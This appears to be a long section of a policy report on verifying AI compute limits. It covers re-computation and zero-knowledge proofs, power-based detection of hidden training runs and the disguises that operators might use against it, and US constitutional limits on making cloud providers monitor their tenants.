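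Training is different because each unit of work is so large. If a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during a run of 10^26 FLOP, re-running 300 of the segments between them takes 30% as much compute as the original run. With 100,000 checkpoints, re-running 300 segments takes only 0.3%, but the 30,000 H100s would have to save a checkpoint every 83 seconds, and for a trillion-weight model the saved weights alone would take up 200 petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise where the developer re-runs a long segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints more often, and the verifier then repeats only a short stretch. This would spare the verifier most of the computation, but the developer would still have to re-run each long segment the verifier picked.

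The equipment is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software, and it handled about 39 million bits a second, while the data centre in their example sends out about 320 billion. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 billion bits a second, and operators can install many gateways side by side, which makes the gap less worrying. But nobody has built the whole gateway. Amodo Design, a hardware company working on taps and re-computation, has graded most of the engineering tasks as not started or not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source simulation of such a tap.

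### Telling a fault from a violation

A check can fail in three ways. If the operator can't supply the traffic behind a hash, Cankaya's overview simply counts that as the operator's failure. If the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, but the cause could also be a wrongly recorded software version or a malfunctioning machine. If the computers in the sealed room disagree with one another, the check produces no verdict and an investigation begins.

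Malfunctions are common in large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have nearly 100 interruptions a day.

Suppose the verifier makes 3,000 checks a day and one honest record in 1,000 fails for technical reasons, producing about three false alarms a day. If the operator falsifies another 0.1% of the records, daily failures rise to about six. On any one day this could be chance, but over a month the verifier would see around 180 failures instead of 90, which is hard to attribute to chance.

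A patient operator could cheat from the first day, however, so that the verifier comes to regard six failures a day as normal. The commenter who objected to exact repetition also argued that a cheater can use false alarms to get the verifier to ignore anomalies. Exact re-computation helps because it rules out one innocent explanation for a failure, that the chips rounded differently. It doesn't help with errors by AI inspectors, which will sometimes misjudge what a conversation was for.

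Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical faults before relying on it, and to agree in advance on how much more the operator must reveal after each kind of failure. That seems necessary, but it is the least developed part of the proposal. Faults on the verifier's side need a limit too, because its computers could block a verdict on purpose, and whether a verdict comes out is one bit of information about the operator's secrets.

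### Proof without re-running

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed room unnecessary. It lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. Here the statement might be that the operator has weights that match this hash, and that running the approved model with them on this request gives this answer. The operator's computers turn the calculation into a long series of equations and produce a proof that the equations hold. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a false statement has almost no chance of passing.

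The difficulty with proving a computation is the time it takes. According to the system overview, a method called zkLLM needs 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, which the same chip can run in less than half a second at 40% utilisation, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long. A fleet of 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day with a model of that size, and proving all of them would take about 158 million A100s.

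Proving only a sample of requests takes far fewer chips. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya assumes that each proof would take ten times as long, following the pattern zkLLM showed on smaller models. The same assurance would then take 1,000 chips. If proof time grew in proportion to model size, it would take 10,000 chips, or 5% of the fleet.

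Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to cover everything but may be fast enough for spot checks on inference. They work with whole numbers and don't naturally reproduce a chip's rounding errors, so the operator would be proving a slightly different calculation from the one that ran. Imitating the rounding inside the proof should be possible in principle, but nobody has done it for a language model, and it would make the proofs even slower. zkLLM also hides a model's weights but not its design, which developers guard closely.

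Proving a training run would take too much computing to be practical. If proofs slowed training as much as they slow inference, proving just 1% of a run would take almost 20 times as much computing as the run itself.

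## Finding work an operator does not declare

Random checks on an operator's records can't find a job that isn't in the records. But the chips running an undeclared job still draw power, so researchers have tried to detect hidden training by measuring power use. Four experiments from 2026 tested this against operators who disguise their training. The methods caught nearly all undisguised training. Some disguises cut the detection rate by more than half, but among the disguises whose effect on training was measured, the hardest to detect made it much slower or made it need much more compute.

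### Why training leaves a trace

Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the finished model on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A developer can spread this energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

High power use alone doesn't prove that a chip is training, since inference on more text can keep it just as busy. The pattern of power use over time is more informative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update distinguishes training most clearly. The chip probably spends most of the update moving weights in and out of memory, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. The current dips briefly and fluctuates more slowly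 than during the forward and backward passes.

The power draw of a large run also pulses, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step. During a pause, an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the pulse from published measurements. In the model, the chips calculate for 55% to 80% of each cycle, the draw then falls by about 30%, and the cycle repeats about once a second.

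The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example draw about 38 megawatts, so a 30% drop would be about 11 megawatts. A swing of that size shows up outside the building. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, recorded a pulse every 2.5 seconds on its grid and at first mistook it for a stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains that the pulse lasts as long as a training step, so its rate differs from run to run. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster ripples, 5 to 30 times a second, and dips when all the chips wait for a checkpoint to finish saving.

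### Readings from the chip itself

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of the readings that Nvidia's chips report about themselves: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data went in and out. The readings don't include any weights, code or training data.

The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. From each 30 seconds of readings, they calculated 166 statistics, such as how much the power draw varied and whether it followed a repeating pattern. They then fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to decide whether a chip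 was training.

The forest was 98.2% accurate on runs held back from the fitting. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs as training. It was also more than 99% accurate on a model of chip left out of the fitting.

The statistics over time seem to matter a lot. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari looked only at how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 non-training setups, 101 fell within the range for training, so a verifier who relied on that ratio would have flagged 35% of them as training.

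They then played both sides for five rounds, inventing disguises as the operator and refitting the forest as the verifier. The original forest missed some disguises completely, but once the fitting included examples of a disguise, the forest caught it every time. A real operator would use a disguise the verifier hasn't seen, so they also tested each of 20 families of disguise on a forest fitted without that family. Detection was 90% or higher for 15 of them. In the last round, where the operator knew exactly how the previous forest worked, detection of new disguises ranged from 43% to 87%.

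Spreading a run over several chips didn't help the operator hide it. The forest detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on machines with up to eight chips, probably because chips that train together exchange data in distinctive ways. This result is encouraging for a verifier looking for a run on 30,000 chips, but it may not hold at that scale.

All these numbers hold only if the readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable when the suspect is a tenant, because the cloud company controls the software that collects the readings. But an operator who owns the chips controls that software itself, and could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari accept that in this case the method needs chips that sign their readings and protect them from tampering.

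An outside power meter would help even if the chip's own readings were genuine. In a test with a desktop computer plugged into a meter, some methods of disguising work made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. This difference did not show up in the chip's readings.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the operator's software by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 to pick up the magnetic field of the current. A physical trace like this is called a side channel. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, compared with one a second from the chip's own sensors, but it measured only the current.

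They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, using 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been fitted on. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings, so the very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary.

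Another 680 recordings contained training under four kinds of disguise. For each kind, the forest was fitted to the other three and tested on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of three kinds and between 48% and 88% of the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip of a weight update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but it also added some false alarms on recordings that hadn't been used to tune the rule.

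The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. If the same reductions applied to a large run, 10^26 FLOP of training on 30,000 H100s would take between 133 and about 310 days instead of 96. An operator might accept that delay if it were not racing competitors.

An operator can't fake this signal by changing a line of software, but the verifier has to place a probe at the chip and prevent the operator from tampering with it. The experiment also covered only one chip. With thousands of chips, a verifier would need either thousands of probes or a way to measure farther from the chips, where their currents combine.

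### One meter for the whole building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the pulse of AI training in the power drawn at a facility's input. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power draw, using their own model for inference and Ko and Zhu's model for training. In each simulation, one large job, either training or inference, took 90% of the peak power while eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background.

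The pulse is hard to follow because it drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so a single overheating chip or congested cable slows the whole run for seconds or hours. In the simulations, a test that looked for a pulse at one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady pulse but only 23% of runs whose pulse drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a wandering tone:

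1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
2. For each piece, measure the strength of the pulse at each of 23 frequencies, and take the logarithm of its ratio to the median strength in that piece.
3. Consider every path that picks one frequency per piece, and give it a score:

score = (sum of the strengths along the path − number of frequency steps it moves) ÷ number of pieces

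4. Take the path with the highest score, and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

Random noise is strong at one frequency in one piece and at another in the next, so a path that follows it must keep jumping, and the penalty for moving lowers its score. A real pulse changes frequency slowly, so its path can stay on high strengths with little penalty. In one example without a large training run, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

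They set the threshold so that 1% of simulations without a large training run would raise a false alarm. At that threshold, the method caught every run whose pulse was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those with the largest drift. The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, which smooth away a pulse that repeats every second, detection fell to 32%.

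Next, they simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. Detection stayed at 95% or higher in 43 of them. In a further test, a stronger version of one disguise hid 73% of the five-minute periods. That version doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from each FLOP. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model with 30 million weights, the two most effective disguises needed 93% and 267% more compute to reach the same result as undisguised training. Better tuning reduced the 93% to 81%.

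A hidden run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would then take the 30,000 H100s about 185 days instead of 96 at the lower overhead, or nearly a year at the higher one. Kimpson and colleagues say they don't know whether the overhead would be the same for a model with a trillion weights as for one with 30 million.

The simulations have other weaknesses. They use pulses that repeat 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, while the one Dominion recorded was slower, at 0.4. The method does search for pulses that slow, but training a large model with longer steps could produce even slower ones. The method also assumes that the chips train in lockstep.

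### When operators smooth the pulse for the grid

Even operators with nothing to hide have a good reason to remove the pulse in their power use. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a data centre's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 times a second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. If all 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 worked on one run, a 30% drop in power would be more than 80 megawatts.

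Meta has already smoothed the power draw of a 150-megawatt cluster with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's smoothing software removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. The power supply in *EasyRider* does similar smoothing in hardware, spreading sudden changes in power draw over thirty seconds or more.

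Power smoothing is probably the biggest problem for a meter at the facility's input. Disguise was expensive in the simulations when operators had to hide the pulse by changing the training itself, but smoothing is cheap and legal, and some utilities effectively require it. If the smoothing happens in separate equipment, the verifier can put a second meter between that equipment and the chips. This doesn't work against Meta's software, which runs on the chips themselves and so smooths the power draw before any meter can measure it.

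A sensitive method may still detect the pulse even if it is too small to trouble the grid. Kimpson and colleagues still caught every simulated run when they made the power draw much flatter. Someone would have to try the method on readings from a cluster like Meta's to find out whether it works there.

### Recording permitted work instead

The first two experiments fitted a classifier to examples of training, so they depended partly on having examples of the right disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead records the permitted work and flags everything else. This applies the permitted list described earlier to electric current instead of code. To avoid being flagged, a hidden job has to look like the declared work, which is harder than not looking like training.

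Kimpson used a current probe to record 23.4 hours of work with a small language model on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A program learned to recognize these three activities from recordings made on several days, and a separate set of recordings determined how unusual a five-second window had to be to be flagged. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the program raised an alarm only when it flagged three out of five overlapping windows.

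On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training within declared inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but with so short a test, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,400 an hour across 30,000 chips, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

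The method also depends entirely on the reference, the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found two ways for it to fail:

- If a declared workload is missing from the reference, the monitor usually flags it. Without recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. This makes the monitor useless, but at least the verifier can tell that something is wrong.
- If the reference is corrupt, the monitor can go quiet. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms on declared work.

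An honest mistake can also make the monitor fail silently. In one test, the program had learned only what text generation looked like, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included an idle chip. The idle chip looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores of real training, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. In the example with the idle chip, the monitor flagged just 0.17% of known training, so this test would have made the fault obvious. But a test that uses ordinary training can miss a fault. When the corrupt threshold caused the monitor to miss the best-disguised training, it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test therefore has to resemble what the operator might be hiding, which the verifier doesn't know.

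Kimpson's main recommendation is that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. A reference recorded in a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An operator with dozens of models and constantly changing traffic would need a much larger reference than the one small model in the experiment did. The experiment doesn't show how fast the recording effort would grow.

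### How much computing can stay hidden

A compute threshold depends instead on how many FLOP the chips have done. Every operation uses energy, so the total electricity used should limit the number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that this limit is loose because the energy per operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100, the measured energy ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers being multiplied.

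The verifier therefore has to allow for a range of energy use by the declared work, and hidden work can fit inside that range:

most hidden operations = (uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, a verifier who knows the declared number format but has only a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hides work equal to 0.41 of the capacity.

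The 0.41 of capacity that can be hidden is about the same as the 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier examples. If the A100 result carried over to the 30,000 H100s, and all the hidden operations were useful for training, the owner could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 94 days without the electricity total revealing it. A verifier who can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions can reduce the share that can be hidden to 0.059, and the hidden run would then take about 1.8 years.

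The total is thus a fairly good check only when combined with checks on declared work. Even then, it only limits the amount of hidden work, and a verifier would still need the pattern over time to tell whether any of that work was training.

### Thirty false alarms in a thousand

Suppose a cloud company has 1,001 customers, one of whom is secretly training a model. The company checks each customer once with the random forest that Rahman and Tajdari built. This classifier has a false-positive rate of about 3%, so it flags about 30 of the 1,000 honest customers. It almost certainly flags the dishonest one too, if that customer uses no disguise. Each of the roughly 31 flagged customers therefore has about a 1 in 31 chance, or 3%, of being guilty, even though the classifier is right 98% of the time.

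This happens because honest customers vastly outnumber dishonest ones. Raising the forest's threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more training. Checking the same customer repeatedly can do better. If every check is independent, the numbers look like this:

| Rule for suspecting a customer | Honest customers suspected, out of 1,000 | Chance of catching undisguised training | Chance of catching training that one check flags 43% of the time |
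|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in one check | 30 | 99% | 43% |
| Flagged in three checks out of three | 0.03 | 97% | 8% |
| Flagged in at least 10 checks out of 100 | about 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The last rule works because an honest customer is flagged in about 3 of 100 checks, while the best-disguised training is flagged in about 43. A hundred 30-second checks take 50 minutes. But if the company starts a new round every 50 minutes, each round produces more false alarms, and after a day it has again suspected about 25 honest customers.

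Kimpson and colleagues used a test that avoids this problem. For each five-minute period, they calculated p, the share of training-free periods with a score at least as high. They then multiplied a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 ÷ (2√p). An ordinary period with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.7, so an honest operator's total tends to shrink. A suspicious period with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so five in a row would take it from 1 to over 1,000, which raises the alarm. In theory, an honest operator has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that total, however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

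This test caught 44% of runs under the most effective disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer wouldn't have caught most of the remaining 13%, because their periods looked no more suspicious on average than honest ones.

The same limitation applies to honest customers. Repeated checks remove false alarms caused by chance, but not those that arise because a customer's normal work looks like training. If all 30 suspected customers do such work, they will still be suspected after 100 checks, and the table's second column will be wrong for them.

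### Jobs that look like training

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that don't train a model, and each of the three classifiers they tested mistook every one for training at least 97% of the time. One workload was a non-AI program with a cycle similar to training's. Another was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and a third came from the chip's own power controller switching back and forth. The other two did some or all of the arithmetic of training but never used the results to update a model.

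A weather simulation on a large cluster might cause the same trouble, because it also advances in steps and its chips exchange results between steps. None of the four experiments tested a weather simulation at that scale.

Kimpson's monitor, which has information only about the permitted work, doesn't distinguish training from other undeclared work. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. That is the correct result if the rule requires operators to declare everything, but the alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The operator may have forgotten to declare a harmless job, and the verifier would have to ask for the job's records and re-run part of it to find out.

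## Cloud providers, privacy and the law

A verifier who wants the records behind a suspicious job on rented chips usually has to get them from the cloud provider. Providers already collect much of what a regulator would want to know, because they need it for billing, but they have also built systems that stop them from seeing their tenants' data and code. The legal limit under the US Constitution seems to be roughly the same. The government can probably make providers hand over payment details and usage figures, but it probably can't make them break into encrypted work.

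### What a provider can see

If a tenant rents 30,000 H100s for 96 days, the provider knows who the tenant is, how it pays, and that it used about 69 million chip-hours. The provider can also measure the power the racks draw and the amount of data going in and out, because it supplies the electricity and the network connection.

The chip-hours set an upper limit on the size of any training run. At full 16-bit speed, 69 million chip-hours allow at most about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The provider can tell from the bill that this tenant could have passed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and that a tenant with a tenth as many chip-hours couldn't have. But the bill would be the same if the tenant had used the chips to answer customers' questions for the 96 days, or had left them idle. Power readings would reveal idle chips, and their pattern over time would often reveal training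 runs.

The content of the work is much better protected. Cloud providers encrypt data on their disks and data moving across their networks, and a tenant can keep the keys. Normally, though, a chip has to unscramble data before calculating with it, and at that moment whoever controls the machine could copy it. Confidential computing removes this weakness. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three biggest cloud companies, all offer it, according to Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*. It generally works like this:

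1. The processor sets aside memory that the rest of the machine, including the provider's own software, can't read.
2. The tenant's software loads into that memory. The hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key from the factory.
3. The tenant checks the signature and the hash. If they are right, the tenant sends the key to its data over an encrypted connection.
4. The processor unscrambles the data only inside the protected memory, and scrambles whatever leaves it.

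| Information | Can the provider normally see it? | With confidential computing? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's identity and payments | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw and volume of traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Stored data, code and weights | Only if it has the keys | Only if it has the keys |
| Data, code and weights in use | Yes, in principle | No |

A verifier could also use the signed hash in step 2. If the tenant's program is on a permitted list, the hardware can confirm that the program is running without revealing the data. However, a Chinese inspector probably wouldn't trust a signature from an American company's chip.

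### Turning billing records into reports

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. Governments already use airlines and banks in this way. Airlines have to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and banks have to keep records and help prevent money laundering.

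Under the proposal, providers would protect AI models from theft, record how much computing power each tenant used, verify what tenants told them or the government, and cut off tenants that broke the rules. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, while the provider's records show 69 million chip-hours on chips that were busy throughout. This doesn't prove that the developer lied, because experiments may have taken up much of the time, but it gives the regulator a good reason to ask for an explanation.

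Heim and colleagues think providers could recognise large training runs and estimate their size from information they mostly have already. The 2026 experiments with chip readings support this, at least where the provider controls the software that collects the readings. But a provider can't check which data a model was trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing will eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

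In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, a practice that banks call "know your customer". Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have had to do the same, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

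The billing records contain most of that information, but not whether a model could help with hacking. As Lu points out, the proposal didn't explain how anyone would decide this. It left the question to the Secretary of Commerce.

The rule seems never to have taken effect. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for reports of training runs, though the proposed rule also drew on an order from his own first term. Lu still called the rule a draft in late 2025. In June 2026 two congressmen introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That bill would be much less necessary if reporting were already compulsory.

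A newer rule does cover cloud computing. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This restricts the rentals that Chinese companies had legally used to get around the chip controls. A provider can comply by finding out who owns its tenants, without knowing what they compute.

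US guidance from May 2025 comes closer to regulating use. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, it warns exporters that they may need a licence if they know a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese company, and the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But a rule that depends on what companies know gives them a reason not to find out. A provider whose customers use confidential computing can truthfully say it doesn't know what they are training.

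### Split runs and private data centres

A developer could avoid a provider's reports by splitting a run among several providers. Using them one after another is much easier than using them at once, which would require the chips to exchange partial results over slow connections. For example, the developer could rent 30,000 H100s from one provider for 32 days, copy the partly trained model to a second provider, continue there for another 32 days, and finish with a third. Each provider would see a job of only about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The file needed to resume the run is several times larger than the weights alone, but copying it over a 10-gigabit connection would take only a few hours.

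The regulator could add up the reports from all the providers, but this works only if each provider reports jobs well below the threshold. If the duty to report started at a tenth of the threshold, a developer would need more than ten providers to avoid being reported. Few companies can rent out tens of thousands of chips, so finding that many providers would be difficult. The developer could still use shell companies to make its jobs look like the work of different tenants, and providers would have to detect this when they check identities.

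The larger gap concerns Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which get most of their chips from their parent companies. Together they accounted for just over half of the computing power that the five leading developers were using in December 2025. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply themselves, so that a developer couldn't escape them by calling its use internal. But this would still be self-reporting, since Google, for example, would be reporting on Google DeepMind. Of the five developers, a regulator would get independent reports only on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips.

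A third way for developers to avoid the scheme is to move abroad. Heim and colleagues expect some to go to countries with weaker rules unless many governments adopt it. They also warn that foreign governments may not want to rent computing power from American providers that report to the US government.

### Phone numbers and phone calls

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable government searches, so officials generally need a warrant to look at something a person can reasonably expect to keep private. In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu examines how this would apply to monitoring compute.

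Usage figures have little Fourth Amendment protection because of the third-party doctrine, under which people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police didn't need a warrant to find out which telephone numbers a man had dialled, because he had given the numbers to the phone company, which recorded them for its own business. The ruling didn't extend to what he said on the calls. Courts have since treated IP addresses and the addresses on emails like dialled numbers. Lu expects them to do the same with the amount of computing power a cloud customer buys and the logs of its use.

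Encrypted data is more like the phone call. When Lu wrote, no court had settled whether people can reasonably expect privacy for encrypted data in the cloud, but several had compared encrypted or password-protected files to a locked container, which police usually can't open without a warrant. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued instead in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never stopped police from translating. The reply is that, unlike a foreign language, a modern encryption key can't be learned or guessed.

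The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital records since Kerr wrote. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to get location records from mobile phone companies, even though the companies are third parties. The Court reasoned that these records reveal a great deal about people, who can hardly avoid creating them.

*Carpenter* makes it less clear how courts would treat the power readings used to detect hidden training. A provider collects these readings in the ordinary course of business, so they resemble dialled numbers. But readings taken every second for three months reveal far more about a tenant's work than a bill does, which makes them more like a phone's location history. The nearest precedent may be *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court decided that police had conducted a search when they pointed a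 heat camera at a house to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. The Court relied mostly on the special protection of the home, though, which a data centre doesn't have.

Foreign cloud customers would have a weaker Fourth Amendment claim than American ones. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's houses in Mexico. The proposed rule of January 2024 covered only foreign customers, so a court might have rejected some of their challenges without considering encryption. However, many of the chips they rented would have been in the United States, and the ruling doesn't settle whether the amendment would apply to searches there.

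### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If Amazon searches a customer's files for its own reasons and tells the police what it found, the amendment doesn't apply to Amazon's search. If the government requires Amazon to search, Amazon acts as its agent, and the search has to meet the same standard as a police search.

Most court rulings on whether an online company acts as a government agent when it searches users' files come from cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires companies to report such images if they find any, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court therefore held that Google was not a government agent when it compared the hashes of its users' files with those of known images. Facebook won a similar case simply by stating that it had its own business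 reasons for monitoring.

By the same reasoning, the government could require cloud providers to report dangerous training runs that they already know about. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal stayed within this limit. A duty to search tenants' training data would probably exceed it, because providers don't seem to search that data now and would have trouble claiming that they had started for their own reasons. The Cloud Security Act avoids the problem by keeping reports voluntary.

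Automatic detection creates another difficulty, because appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee viewed. Two courts have said they do, because the police would learn more from opening the file than the company had. Two others have said they don't, one of them because Google's matching of known images was so reliable.

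A classifier that looks for training is much less reliable than that. In the earlier example of 1,001 customers, a customer flagged by a single check had only about a 3% chance of being guilty. Even the more permissive courts would probably not let officials open a tenant's files on that basis, and a judge would probably refuse a warrant. Repeated checks would strengthen the case, but after the first flag a regulator could only ask the tenant for an explanation.

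A provider could also try to get its tenants' consent through its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether this works. One court held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scans of his OneDrive folders by accepting the company's terms. Another held that people can still expect privacy for their email after agreeing that the provider may look at it. The terms of the three big cloud companies leave tenants in control of their data and include no notice of monitoring for the police, so Lu doubts that accepting them amounts to consent.

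### Making a company write a back door

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, and a reporting duty makes a company speak. Courts usually allow such a duty if the information is factual and uncontroversial and reporting it isn't too much of a burden. A duty to report that a customer used 30,000 chips for 96 days would easily qualify. Courts would apply a much stricter test to a duty to report whether a model could help hackers, because that is partly a matter of opinion.

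The strictest test would apply if the government ordered a provider to build a way around its own encryption. The closest precedent is from 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get past the security on a killer's iPhone. Apple objected, partly by arguing that the order compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never settled the question.

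Lu argues that such an order to a cloud provider would probably be unconstitutional. The argument has three steps:

1. Code can be speech, as judges held when they struck down the licensing of encryption software in the 1990s.
2. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have publicly promised to protect their tenants' data. Code that breaks this protection would force them to express a view on privacy that they reject.
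3. The government can compel speech of this kind only for a compelling reason and by a narrow method. A back door into every tenant's data isn't narrow, since very few tenants are training dangerous models. It also might not work, because those few could add their own encryption.

The second step is the weakest. Critics reply that software that only performs a function isn't speech, and many courts treat purely functional code differently. Lu answers that encryption code is both functional and expressive, because it carries out the companies' public promises. But a carmaker that advertises its cars' top speed could say the same about the software in a speed limiter, and courts would probably reject that argument. The third step seems stronger. A court that doubted whether a back door was speech could still be troubled by how many innocent tenants the back door would expose.

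| What a rule would make a provider do | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Report tenants' identities, payments and chip-hours | Lawful |
| Report runs above a compute threshold | Lawful, if the provider already has the figures |
| Report dangerous runs that it already knows about | Lawful |
| Hand over detailed power readings for months | Unclear |
| Judge whether a tenant's model could be misused | Doubtful under the First Amendment |
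| Search tenants' data and code | Probably subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits |
| Build a tool to decrypt tenants' data | Probably unconstitutional, but untested |

All of this concerns American law and companies that rent out chips. A company that owns its data centre hasn't given its usage figures to a third party. The government can still require it to report them, as it can with a cloud provider. To send inspectors into the building to clamp probes on the power cables, the government would need more authority, probably a warrant or a statute that allows inspections.

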